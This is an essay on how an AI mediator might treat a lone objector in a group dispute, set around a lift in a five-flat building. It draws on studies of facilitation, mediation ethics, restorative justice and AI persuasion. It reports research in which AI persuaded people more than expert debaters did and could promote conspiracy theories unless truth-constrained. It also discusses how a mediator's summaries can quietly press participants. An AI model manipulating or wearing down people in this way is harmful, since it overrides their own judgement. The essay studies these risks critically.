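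An AI that only looks for common ground may leave an objector worse off. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students discuss two Dutch climate policies, one with each of two AIs. One AI voiced perspectives from a national survey that were missing from the group, and the other summarised the discussion and sought common ground. When the AI voiced missing perspectives, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned. The evidence is weak because there were only four groups, but the result deserves a larger test because the Habermas Machine and similar systems are designed to find common ground.

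The other approach is to draw out the people who are there. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups, with 1,475 people in total, to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each group had either no help, a single reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or an AI that posted every 90 seconds. Groups with the AI brought up about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help. In 61% of the AI groups, every member contributed something new, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. But 23% of the AI groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups with no help, a difference that could easily be chance.

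The AI got people talking partly by calling on them. On average, 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Some participants appreciated being prompted, but one felt pressured and "singled out". Being called on might be much worse than annoying for an objector who is keeping quiet on purpose.

The AI that Córdova and colleagues tested improved decisions, but this one didn't. One likely reason is that their three group members began with three different favourites, so they disagreed before the AI said anything. In the city task, everyone's own facts pointed to the same wrong city, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups almost always fail in that situation. But the AI in the hiring task also chose when to speak and argued against early agreement, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

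Córdova and colleagues also compared an AI that messaged each member privately with one that addressed the whole group. Both led to the same share of correct decisions, but participants preferred the group-wide AI, and some distrusted an AI that told each of them something different. Both also produced nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. More agreement is welcome when there is a right answer, but in the lift dispute it might only mean that the ground-floor owner had given up sooner.

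### How strongly does someone object?

Butler (1987), in *On Conflict and Consensus*, a handbook for activist groups, tells facilitators to ask "Are there any unresolved concerns?" instead of "Does everyone agree?" The first question lets a shy person raise a concern without contradicting the whole room. Butler also wants groups to list every concern before anyone defends the proposal, since an early rebuttal may discourage the next person from speaking.

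Kaner and his colleagues at the consultancy Community At Work replaced yes and no with a scale of eight steps.

| Step | Answer | What the person means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole-hearted endorsement | I like this |
| 2 | Agreement with a minor point of contention | It has a flaw, but it will do |
| 3 | Support with reservations | I can live with it |
| 4 | Abstain | It doesn't affect me |
| 5 | More discussion needed | I don't understand it well enough |
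| 6 | Don't like but will support | I'd rather not, but I won't hold you up |
| 7 | Serious disagreement | Don't expect my help |
| 8 | Veto | I block it |

The scale is most useful for people at step 6, who would say "yes" to a simple question without mentioning their dislike. Community At Work's version, *Gradients of Agreement*, divides the lower end differently, separating people who want their disagreement in writing but will go along with the majority from people who ask to be excused from carrying out the decision. The effect of standing aside or blocking depends on the group's rules.

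Kaner treats the result as a poll, not a vote, and groups can repeat it. He includes a consultant's account of a divided university faculty whose members gave their numbers, talked through their fears and misunderstandings, and were nearly unanimous the second time. They may well have found that they agreed more than they thought. But people who announce a number in front of their colleagues are also under the pressure that Asch studied. It would be safer for everyone to write their number down before anyone speaks, and an AI could collect the numbers privately in seconds.

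Kaner says it is surprisingly common for a large majority to support a proposal while one or two people strongly object. He thinks whether the group should keep working on those objections depends on how much it needs everyone's strong support, for instance because the stakes are high or the effects will last. These are mostly reasons the group might need the objector, so they give less protection to the ground-floor owner, who doesn't have to do anything for the lift to run, than to someone whose work the others relied on.

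### Five reasons for the same objection

The scale measures how strongly someone objects, but the ground-floor owner could be at step 8 for very different reasons. The table lists five, with a question to help tell each from the next.

| Cause | What she might be thinking | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The motor will keep me awake. (It is silent.) | If you turned out to be wrong about the noise, would you still object? |
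| Different values | Nobody should cut into a beautiful old staircase. | Would you still object if the lift cost you nothing, in money or in light? |
| A real loss | I'll lose my light and pay 20 for something I don't need. | If the others reduced your loss, would you ask for less? |
| Bargaining for more | They would have to pay me 30 to make up for this, but they can afford 50. | Is there an offer you would accept today and stick to? |
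| Bad faith | I'll keep finding problems until they give up. | |

If she would drop the objection once she knew the facts, she was missing information. If she would object even to a lift that left her no worse off, she and her neighbours have different values. The third question works better as a real offer than as a hypothetical. If the upper owners offer to move the shaft away from her windows and excuse her from paying, she should want less if she was worried about a real loss. If she still wants the full amount, she is bargaining.

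Bargaining isn't misconduct. After the upper owners cover her loss of 30, they still have 20 left between them, and it isn't obvious that they should keep it all. But she has a reason to overstate her loss, so the mediator can't simply accept her figure.

Bad faith means taking part with no intention of reaching an agreement or keeping one. It's hard to identify, because a sincere participant who values daylight above any sum of money will also refuse every offer. A better sign than refusal is that a participant's reasons change each time the group addresses one. Even then, Butler recommends assuming good will and asking the person to explain how their actions help the group.

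An objection can have several causes at once. Suppose 4 of the ground-floor owner's loss of 30 comes from expecting noise that won't happen. When she learns this, her loss falls to 26. If she still asks for 40, 26 of that covers a real loss and the other 14 is bargaining. She may also love the staircase. An AI mediator that has to put each objection into one category would misjudge her objection.

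### The principled-objection test

Groups that decide by consensus need a way to stop one member from blocking everything. Butler's rule is that a blocking objection must rest on a principle the group shares, not on the objector's own preferences, unless the well-being of the whole group is at stake. The group decides whether an objection qualifies. It can drop a concern it finds unprincipled, and it can declare a concern resolved if the objector turns down a reasonable solution. If the concern qualifies, the objector chooses whether to block the proposal or stand aside.

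This suits the kind of group Butler was writing for. The handbook grew out of the Pledge of Resistance in Boston, whose 3,500 signers had joined for a common purpose. If one of them had blocked a march because she disliked the route, the others could fairly have told her that this wasn't a good enough reason, and someone who disagreed more deeply could leave.

The five owners never signed up to a cause, and the ground-floor owner can't leave without selling her home. Her objection is personal, so the test would probably reject it. The four upper owners want the lift for equally personal reasons, but nobody asks them for a principle because the test applies only to the person who objects. They also decide whether her loss counts, even though they gain from ignoring it.

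She could get round this by rewording her complaint. If she said that no owner should have to pay for the others' convenience, she would be stating a principle, although her loss would be the same. The test therefore favours people who are good at making their interests sound like principles. An AI mediator that applied it literally would discount an objector who simply said what the plan would cost her.

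Butler's handbook does tell groups to try to resolve every concern, and reserves the test for deciding which ones can block a proposal. That gives the ground-floor owner a hearing, but no protection if the others run out of ideas or patience. A fairer test would be whether the objector faces a loss that the others wouldn't accept in her place. Disliking the colour of the lift doors would fail this test, but losing 30 would pass, since none of the upper owners would accept that loss.

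### What a text-based mediator misses

An AI that only reads text has less to go on than a human mediator when it tries to work out whether someone objects, and why. If the ground-floor owner goes quiet in a group chat, she may be content, afraid or busy. The AI can't see her glance at the fourth-floor owner before she answers. A camera would let it see the glance, but wouldn't show that he once lent her money. The AI also can't stand in her kitchen at noon, as a human mediator could, to see how much light the shaft would block. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully pick up social cues and relationships from text. Córdova and colleagues tested theirs on strangers who met once, and don't know how well it would work with people who have a history.

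The AI can ask all five owners the same questions privately and at the same time, which is an advantage if they trust the convenor not to read their answers.

Some wrong diagnoses do much more harm than others. If the mediator mistakes a misunderstanding for a real loss, the owners may pay to soundproof a motor that is already silent. If he mistakes a conviction about the staircase for a loss and offers her money, she may feel that her neighbours are trying to buy her. Mistaking a loss for a conviction looks more respectful, but he then gives up on a deal because he thinks no offer could change her mind, when 30 would have been enough.

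Mistaking bargaining for a real loss could cost the upper owners up to 20 more than necessary, but together they would still be no worse off than without a lift. The opposite mistake is worse, because the upper owners wait for her to lower her price when she can't. If she has a veto, the building never gets its lift, and if the majority can bind her, she bears the whole loss of 30.

Falsely accusing a participant of bad faith may be the hardest mistake to undo, because she then has good reason to stop telling the mediator anything. If the mediator misses real bad faith, the group wastes meetings and perhaps some concessions, but it can often expose the bad faith by offering exactly what she said she would accept. The mediator should therefore check first for missing information, which takes little effort, and consider bad faith only after the other explanations have failed.

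## Challenging a participant's position

A mediator who suspects that an objector is mistaken usually starts with questions. The standard technique, called reality testing, is to ask the participant to compare the offer with what they could get by walking away. People sometimes refuse a deal because they expect to do better without it, and the comparison checks whether that expectation is sound.

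### Reality testing

Suppose an old clause in the building's deeds might give each owner a veto, but only a court can decide whether it does. One proposal would excuse the ground-floor owner from paying her 20 towards the lift, though she would still lose 10 in light and quiet. She rejects the proposal because she is sure the clause protects her.

The mediator asks what she will do if there is no agreement, and she says she will go to court. He then asks what happens if she wins or loses, and how likely she thinks each result is. If she wins, there is no lift and she gets 0, and if she loses, she gets −30. With a 90% chance of winning, going to court is worth −3 on average, so she is right to refuse a proposal that leaves her at −10. With a 50% chance, going to court is worth −15, so the proposal is better. The two options are equal when her chance of winning is two in three, or somewhat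 higher once she counts legal fees.

The mediator asks the participant why she thinks her chance is 90% and suggests ways to check, such as showing the clause to a lawyer. The mediator then leaves the decision to her, because she may care about things that aren't in the figures.

Her neighbours also have a walk-away option, which depends on the same clause. They gain 50 between them if her veto fails and 0 if it holds.

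| Chance that her veto holds | Her walk-away option | The upper owners' walk-away option |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −3 | 5 |
| 50% | −15 | 25 |
| 10% | −27 | 45 |

If everyone put her chance of winning in court at 50%, the proposal would suit both sides. She would get −10 instead of −15, and the upper owners would gain 30 instead of 25, because they would pay the full 100 for a lift they value at 130. But people in a dispute often overrate their own chances. Suppose her true chance is 50%, but she thinks it is 90% and they think it is 10%. They expect 45 from a court case, so they will give up at most 5 of the 50 they would gain by winning, which would leave her at −25.

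If the mediator tests only her expectations and lowers her estimate of winning to an accurate 50%, there is still no deal, because −25 is worse than the −15 she now expects. She will sign only if he keeps going until she is as pessimistic about her case as her neighbours are confident in theirs. At 10% she expects −27 and will accept −25, which is 10 worse than her real prospects in court. Each of his questions might have sounded reasonable. If he had tested the upper owners just as hard, the original proposal would have looked good to both sides.

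Mediators often test expectations in a caucus, a private meeting with one party. There the dissenting owner can admit a weakness in her case without her neighbours using it against her, and can change her mind without them watching. But she can't hear whether the mediator asks them equally hard questions, and they can't correct him if he misdescribes their case. In a group meeting everyone hears the same thing, but she has to defend herself in front of four people. It seems best to go through shared facts, such as the wording of the clause, with everyone present, and to ask about each side's chances in private. An AI mediator could hold all five private conversations at once, but it should tell the owners it is doing so, because some participants in Córdova and colleagues' experiment distrusted an AI that messaged people separately.

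Reality testing is harsher when a majority vote would certainly bind the ground-floor owner, because almost any offer is then better than the −30 she would get from the vote. A mediator who points this out is telling the truth but also passing on her neighbours' threat. He can at least say that the −30 would be their choice, and ask them whether they mean to impose it on someone they will go on living near.

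### Should a mediator evaluate?

In 1996 the American law professor Leonard Riskin published a grid for classifying mediators, which people in the field still argue about. One axis separates facilitative mediators, who help the parties assess the case themselves, from evaluative mediators, who assess it for them and may predict what a court would do. The other axis separates a narrow view of the problem, usually the legal claim, from a broad one that includes the parties' underlying interests. Here is what each kind of mediator might tell the ground-floor owner.

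| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | What does your lawyer think the clause means? | What would make it bearable to live beside the shaft? |
| Evaluative | A court would probably let the majority build. | You should let them build, but with the shaft on the north side. |

Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love replied in the same year that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms. People who expect a mediator to give an opinion try to persuade the mediator instead of talking to each other, and they confide in the mediator less, as Stulberg also warned. The opinion will usually favour one side, which gives the other side less reason to trust the mediator. Defenders of evaluation answer that many people hire a mediator because they want an informed view of their case. Riskin later replaced "facilitative" and "evaluative" with "elicitive" and "directive", partly because an assessment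 can help people decide for themselves.

American rules have become more permissive about mediators giving opinions. Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, cites a 1999 North Carolina rule that a mediator should never express an opinion on a proposal. The state's current standards let mediators give an opinion as a last resort to a party who asks. California allows mediators to say how the law applies to the facts, as long as they don't advise anyone what position to take. In Florida, mediators can discuss possible outcomes but can't predict what the judge assigned to the case will do.

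A ban on opinions is hard to enforce because a question can contain one. "Do you really expect a judge to read the clause that way?" is an evaluation, especially from someone who knows the law. If the mediator openly gives a view and the reasons for it, the participant can at least dispute them. Saying nothing also disadvantages people without a lawyer, like Stulberg's tenant, who didn't know that the law entitled her to three times her deposit.

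AI weakens the case for having the mediator evaluate the clause, because the ground-floor owner and her neighbours can each get a rough legal assessment in seconds from a system of their own choosing. The mediator can then ask why the answers differ. If an AI mediator does assess the clause, it should give all five owners the same assessment, including the same reasons and doubts.

### What a mediator may say to get a deal

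The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (October 2025) addresses how truthful lawyers must be when they mediate. According to the mediation company JAMS, it is the association's first opinion to apply the rules of professional conduct directly to lawyers acting as mediators, though it is guidance and not binding law.

A lawyer negotiating for a client may say that the client won't go above $100,000 when he would, because the other side expects such bluffs and discounts them. A lawyer acting as a mediator may not bluff this way. The American Bar Association reasons that people take a mediator's statements at face value because the mediator is neutral, so a bluff they would discount from an opponent could change their decision.

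If the mediator knows that the upper owners would pay more, he must not tell the ground-floor owner that she has heard their best offer. He may report that they call it their best offer, as long as he makes clear that these are their words and doesn't suggest that he believes them. He must also avoid "inappropriate gloss" when he describes one side's position to the other.

The most disputed part of the opinion concerns advice. A mediator may say how a court is likely to rule, but may not tell a party that a settlement is in their best interest, because the party might think the mediator is acting as their lawyer. The mediator may still give truthful information that makes the answer obvious. Waldman doubts that this distinction means much. Under the opinion, a mediator could predict that a court would award between $250,000 and $500,000, but couldn't add that the party should therefore accept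 an offer of $400,000. Waldman also objects to the idea that mediators should be indifferent to whether a settlement is good for the people who sign it.

The difference between predicting how a court would rule and recommending a choice does seem to matter when a decision involves more than money. A mediator can tell the ground-floor owner that a court would probably side with her neighbours and still leave her to weigh that risk against her daylight. If he tells her that accepting is in her best interest, he makes that judgment for her, and he may have guessed wrongly how much she values the light.

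Opinion 518 says much less about pressure than about deception. Its honesty rules wouldn't stop a mediator who says only true things from wearing people down over a long day, the tactic Best wants to forbid.

The opinion also casts doubt on a trick that many mediators learn in training. People tend to reject an idea because it came from their opponent, so a mediator may present one side's idea as his own. Waldman thinks mediators now have to consider whether this is a lie. Lee and colleagues' chat system did much the same when it posted a junior's message as the AI's opinion. The American Bar Association regulates only lawyers, but its reasoning applies to any mediator people believe is neutral, including software.

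### Challenge in restorative justice

Restorative justice brings an offender together with the victim, and sometimes their families, to discuss the harm and how to repair it. The facilitator doesn't decide the outcome, but the offender is expected to answer for the harm. Researchers have recorded what facilitators say in these meetings, and their records provide unusually detailed evidence of how a challenge can turn into control.

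The main safeguard, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 2002, is that the process must seek to avoid domination. Langford (2025), in *The facilitator’s role in shaping the restorative justice narrative*, quotes him as calling this a "fundamental standard". In practice, it means giving everyone with a stake "a meaningful opportunity to speak and be heard". The idea comes from a theory of freedom that Braithwaite developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A facilitator can therefore dominate a meeting while being kind to everyone in it. Braithwaite also held that remorse and apology are worth hoping for, but nobody should demand them.

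Practice has often fallen short of this standard. Carolyn Hoyle, Richard Young and Roderick Hill evaluated a Thames Valley scheme in which police officers ran restorative sessions when cautioning offenders. They reported in 2002 that facilitators controlled discussions and outcomes. The European Forum for Restorative Justice describes observations from Northern Ireland of young people facing a room full of adults, in a process that often seemed to follow a script leading to an apology. It adds that such practices aren't typical of all restorative work.

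Langford used conversation analysis, a method that examines talk line by line, on audio recordings of four meetings in the UK. The facilitators asked offenders more questions than they asked victims. Victims mostly got open questions, which let them answer at length. Offenders also got closed questions with an assertion built in, which made it hard to disagree. If an offender's answer didn't show enough responsibility, the facilitator asked again and suggested one that did. When one victim played down the harm, the facilitator also questioned this and suggested that it had been worse.

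The facilitators' summaries were harder to resist than their questions. *So, your words weren't twisted were they?* (Langford, Birkbeck and Smith, 2025) analyses a 55-minute meeting in a prison between a man given the name Brian and the probation officer he had threatened to kill. The facilitator was also a probation officer, and Brian had no supporter with him. Brian explained that he had been about to leave prison with nowhere to live and no help from the drug teams, and felt he was "left there to just basically rot". The facilitator summarised this as feeling that services "generally weren't supporting" him and that he had been "let down", and Brian said yes.

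His complaint about what other people had failed to do had become a description of his feelings. Later he said he was asking for help and felt he wasn't getting it. Shortly afterwards, the facilitator summed up that he was still angry but was "getting some support". The researchers counted 19 such restatements by the people in the meeting. Only one led to open disagreement, when the facilitator rejected Brian's claim that the authorities had twisted his words. He argued back, she repeated her version, and he gave in.

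Four meetings are too few to show how common this is, and most of the detail about summaries comes from just one of them. Much larger surveys suggest that participants like the process. Joanna Shapland and colleagues evaluated three schemes for the UK Ministry of Justice. In 2007 they reported that 85% of victims and 80% of offenders in one scheme were satisfied with their meeting. The contrast with the Thames Valley may come partly from who ran the sessions. In an earlier paper that Langford cites, Shapland's team found that facilitators followed a set order of topics but let participants raise their own points.

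Participants can also be satisfied with a process that controls them. At the end of the prison meeting, Brian said he felt better in himself because it had cleared the air a little, so he would probably have rated it well. A survey can't detect a change to a participant's meaning that the participant accepted without noticing, so high ratings for an AI mediator wouldn't prove that it had represented people fairly.

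### What carries over to an objector

The comparison with restorative justice fails on an important point, because a participant whose interests conflict with the group's has not necessarily committed an offence. Douglas, Sager and Field explain in *Hearing the voices of Victorian conferencing practitioners* that a young person in Victoria, Australia, could join a conference only after pleading guilty or being found guilty, so a facilitator who pressed for an admission could point to an offence. Three of the five facilitators they interviewed said that the goal of rehabilitating the offender affected how they understood neutrality.

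The ground-floor owner has done nothing wrong. She bought a flat with no lift shaft beside it and wants to keep it that way. A mediator who keeps asking her how her refusal makes the fourth-floor owner feel, until she expresses regret, is treating disagreement as misconduct. Occasionally an objector has done something wrong, such as breaking an earlier promise to the group. The mediator can then raise the broken promise, but breaking it doesn't make the objector wrong about the lift.

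An AI mediator's wording can also press a participant, as a human facilitator's can. Suppose the ground-floor owner says, "I'd be sitting in the dark so that the rest of you don't have to climb the stairs." The mediator might summarise this as "The ground-floor owner has some concerns about natural light." This leaves out her point that other people would gain at her expense, though it isn't exactly false. If she says "yes, roughly", the group goes on to discuss lamps instead of her objection.

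She has several reasons not to correct the summary. She would have to interrupt and might seem fussy about words when she is already holding everyone up. A polite summary also sounds like proof that somebody listened. An AI mediator may summarise after every few messages, so the small changes can build up, and its written version may become the record everyone consults later.

Langford suggests that facilitators consider subtle changes of wording to encourage accountability, as a less intrusive method than direct questions. That may suit a meeting whose agreed aim is for an offender to take responsibility. It seems wrong for a mediator, because a participant can see that a question is a challenge but may not notice a change of wording. The American Bar Association's warning about gloss is a better guide. An AI mediator should quote the objector's own words beside its summary and ask what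 it has missed, which invites correction more than "Is that right?" does. If it thinks the objector is exaggerating, it should say so separately.

### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI mediator may also be much better than a human at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to shift British participants' views on policy questions in text chats lasting about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of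 human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it delivered. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters with extra coaching. Short, slow messages might therefore make an AI mediator less overwhelming, although it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

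Participants were poor at noticing errors. How often a persuader's claims were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. We therefore can't expect an objector to protect herself by spotting false claims.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Giving up part of a bonus is closer to what a mediator asks of an objector than stating an opinion is, though £1 is far less than the 30,000 that the ground-floor owner stands to lose. She also knows her own flat well, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.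 The policy results may therefore overstate how easily an AI could persuade her.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is fairly reassuring for political persuasion, but an agreement remains in force after the persuasion wears off. The ground-floor owner could agree to the lift in March, change her mind by December and still have it outside her window. A waiting period before she signs would help, especially if she can talk to someone else in the meantime.

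In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much weaker effects when the persuasion was hidden in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

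The paper argues that experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't make people sit through a persuasive conversation. In mediation, however, the owners have come to talk about the lift, the subject never changes, and the ground-floor owner may fear what the others will decide if she leaves. Her situation is closer to the conversation that moved people by 21 points. The study also doesn't show that hiding an aim makes persuasion harmless, because the hidden and open versions also differed in how much they focused on the topic.

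Telling an AI mediator to inform people and not to persuade them may not be enough to limit its influence. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI with that instruction reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one that was trying to persuade. Only an AI told to avoid facts and arguments had a substantially smaller effect. This is useful when an objector has her facts wrong, because plain evidence can correct her. But it also means that an AI mediator has a large influence through its choice of facts, even if it never recommends anything.

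### Limits on a fair challenge

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A mediator should challenge a participant through persuasion, and the evidence above suggests four limits that would help prevent the challenge from becoming manipulative.

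**The challenge must be true.** Since listeners rarely catch false claims, whoever builds the mediator has to prevent them. This looks at least partly achievable. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less able to mislead. The mediator also has to avoid misleading by omission. If it tells the ground-floor owner about three court cases that owners like her lost, it should also mention the two they won.

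**The challenge must be open.** She should know that the mediator is questioning her position, where its information comes from and whether her neighbours are getting the same treatment. Openness may not make her any harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning did make people harder to persuade in two studies with 3,208 people. The results may differ because the first project dealt with factual beliefs and the second with political attitudes. Either way, she needs to know what the mediator is doing so she can decide whether to continue the conversation or get advice elsewhere.

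**Challenges must apply equally to the majority.** The court example shows what happens when a mediator corrects only one side's overconfidence. An AI could easily do this by accident. If its instructions are to question anyone who disagrees with the current draft, all its questions will go to the ground-floor owner, even though the instructions don't name her. The AI should also ask the fourth-floor owner whether the lift is really worth 40 to him, and ask all four what they would say if the shaft ran past their own windows. It doesn't need to invent doubts for balance. If the deeds clearly settle whether she has a veto, it should be equally blunt with whichever side is wrong.

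**The mediator must stop challenging a participant who understands the offer and still refuses it.** It can check her understanding by asking her to describe, in her own words, the offer and what will probably happen if she turns it down. If her account is right and she still says no, she isn't refusing because of a misunderstanding. More arguments would only wear her down, and doing that for her own good would be paternalistic. This limit matters more for an AI than for a human mediator because software doesn't get tired. The AI should return to the subject only if the offer changes or someone learns something new.

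"Understood" needs a careful definition that doesn't require agreement, since a mediator who is sure that the lift is a good idea may take every refusal as proof that the participant hasn't understood it. She also shouldn't have to prove that she understands before anyone respects her answer. If the mediator has explained the offer clearly and she doesn't want to discuss it, he can note that she declined and leave her alone.

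## Changing the proposal to meet the objector's interests

When an objector understands an offer and still refuses it, the mediator can try to find a better one. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* has a rule for this stage, "Never Trade Interests for Relationships", which means that nobody should press a participant to give up her interests for harmony or to make the process succeed. The ground-floor owner may accept the lift as a kindness to her neighbours, but the mediator shouldn't tell her that a good neighbour would. People usually aim that appeal at whoever disagrees, even though the other four could restore harmony just as well by dropping the lift. The rule also protects the first-floor owner, who gains least from the lift and might be pressed to pay extra to save the deal.

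### Trading across issues

Two people can trade when they rank things differently, because each can give up something that matters more to the other. When a yes-or-no question, such as whether to build a lift, seems to leave nothing to trade, the manual recommends breaking it into parts. The owners can then discuss where the shaft goes, what hours the lift runs and who pays for the next repair to the building.

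Suppose that moving the shaft to the north wall costs an extra 4 and cuts the ground-floor owner's loss of light and quiet from 10 to 3. The building's total gain then rises from 20 to 23. The manual recommends looking for changes like this with "what if" questions, which a neutral person sometimes has to ask in private. If the mediator asks the owner in front of everyone whether she could live with a lift that stopped running at eleven each night, and she says yes, her neighbours learn what she would settle for.

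It helps to negotiate the parts together. If the owners fix the position of the shaft on Monday and the payments on Tuesday, the upper owners have no reason on Monday to spend 4 on her daylight. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) uses theory and laboratory experiments to show that people who know how much they could gain in total, but not which terms would achieve it, can reach the best deal if they bargain over whole packages but not if they negotiate each item separately. In the laboratory experiments in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), good agreements also depended on bundling. Giving bargainers more information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also backfire by encouraging risk-taking.

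The mediator can search for a package without a complete list of everyone's private values. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes software that questions the participants in rounds and uses their answers to choose what to propose next. An owner who is wary of the mediator might be more willing to answer a question about one package than to put a value on everything she cares about.

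### Contingent terms

People who disagree about the future can still sign the same agreement if its terms depend on what happens. The ground-floor owner expects the motor to wake her, and her neighbours are sure it won't. They could promise to pay her 10 if a meter in her bedroom records noise above an agreed level at night during the first year. If she puts the chance of that at 50% and they put it at 10%, the promise is worth 5 to her and they expect it to cost them 1.

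The promise also gives the mediator a hint about whether she is sincere. If she had invented the noise problem to get a better price, she would rather have cash. (She might also prefer cash because she doesn't trust her neighbours to pay.)

Someone has to take the measurements. In *Deliberative Democracy and Dispute Resolution*, Susskind (2009) imagines a city of about 30,000 people deciding whether to allow a factory that would bring jobs but might harm health. About forty representatives agree on a revised plan, with voluntary payments and contingent commitments that go well beyond what the city could legally demand. A joint committee monitors the results, and the developer pays its staff. This saves the city money but gives the staff a reason to be lenient. The five owners would do better to choose an independent acoustician before the work starts, though the acoustician could measure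 only how loud the motor is, not how much it bothers her.

### Paying the ground-floor owner

If the mediator has established that the ground-floor owner faces a real loss and isn't objecting on principle, money may be the simplest remedy. If the others excuse her from paying her share, she still loses 10, but they can compensate her from the 30 they have to spare after paying the full 100.

Suppose the upper owners pay her 12, so that she ends up slightly better off than she is today. They must then pay 112 in total, and it matters how they divide it.

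| Owner | She pays nothing; the others split 100 equally | She receives 12; the others split 112 equally | She receives 12; the others split 112 in proportion to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor | 15 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Third floor | 10 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Second floor | 5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| First floor | 0 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Ground floor | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| All five | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the upper owners split the payment equally, each pays 28 and the first-floor owner ends up 3 worse off, so the mediator has satisfied one objector but created another. If the upper owners instead pay in proportion to what the lift is worth to them, each pays about 86% of that value and all five owners gain.

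Other packages also work. For example, the upper owners could pay her 14 and divide the cost so that everyone gains exactly 4. Each package divides the same total gain of 20 differently, so the mediator should show the owners several.

The proportional package makes all five owners better off only in comparison with having no lift. If a majority can certainly bind the objector, the fourth-floor owner gets 20 from a simple vote and 5.5 from the package, so he would accept the package only if he cared about fairness or about getting on with her. If a court has to decide whether she has a veto, he does better by waiting for the ruling unless she has at least a 72% chance of winning.

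She can also ask for much more than 12. Her loss of 10 is the least she would accept, but her neighbours would still gain slightly if they paid her 29. These figures don't determine a price between 10 and 30.

In other buildings, no payment would satisfy both sides. If her loss were 40, the upper owners would have to pay her at least that much, but they have only 30 to spare. The lift would leave the owners 10 worse off in total, however they shared the money. The mediator could look for a design that harmed her less. If there isn't one, an agreement may be inappropriate, according to the manual, and the mediator should say so. The original plan would still win a vote by 4 to 1, because the upper owners would gain 50 while she lost 60.

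### The single text

The mediator can carry one draft from person to person and ask each to improve it, instead of having each side write its own ideal agreement. Leaving names off the changes avoids the reflex rejection of an opponent's idea, which Susskind calls reactive devaluation, without the mediator having to present the idea as his own. This would only partly work in the lift case, since everyone can guess who asked for the shaft to go on the north wall.

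The mediator keeps revising the proposal until nobody can suggest an improvement. AI systems can now do the redrafting, so a round of revision that once took a week of visits may take minutes.

However, the rule about what counts as an improvement can hurt the objector. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Group Negotiation Challenges and Solutions*, any change an objector suggests must make the proposal acceptable to her "without making it worse for anyone else". Suppose the first draft is the original plan, in which all five owners pay 20. Any money the ground-floor owner receives would have to come from a neighbour, so the rule excludes every payment to her. She could ask for the shaft to go on the north wall if she paid the extra 4 herself, which would improve her result from −30 to −27. After that, no change could benefit one owner without making the plan worse for another.

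Economists call such an outcome Pareto-optimal. The search software described above stops when it finds one. But a plan can be Pareto-optimal whether it leaves her at −27 or with a gain, so a mediator that uses this rule should start from a draft that leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a lift.

### Why the mediator can't simply ask

If the mediator knew that her loss was 10, he could suggest a payment a little above that. But only she knows how much she minds the shaft, and if the payment depends on her answer, she has a reason to say 25.

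Suppose she can name one final price, and knows only that her neighbours could spare anything from 0 to 40, with every amount equally likely. If she asks for 12, she has a 70% chance of gaining 2, which is worth 1.4 on average. If she asks for 25, she has a 37.5% chance of gaining 15, which is worth 5.6 on average. No other price does better, so she asks for 25. Her actual neighbours, with 30 to spare, would pay it. But in half of the cases where a lift is worth building, her price would be too high and everyone would lose out.

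Her neighbours have the opposite temptation, to understate what the lift is worth to them. Under the proportional package, the fourth-floor owner pays about 34.5 because he said the lift was worth 40 to him. If he had said 30, he would have paid 28. If all four took 10 off their true values, their stated values would total 90, and the mediator would wrongly conclude that they couldn't afford 112.

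Better rules can reduce this problem but can't always remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object. They made these assumptions:

- Each person knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other.
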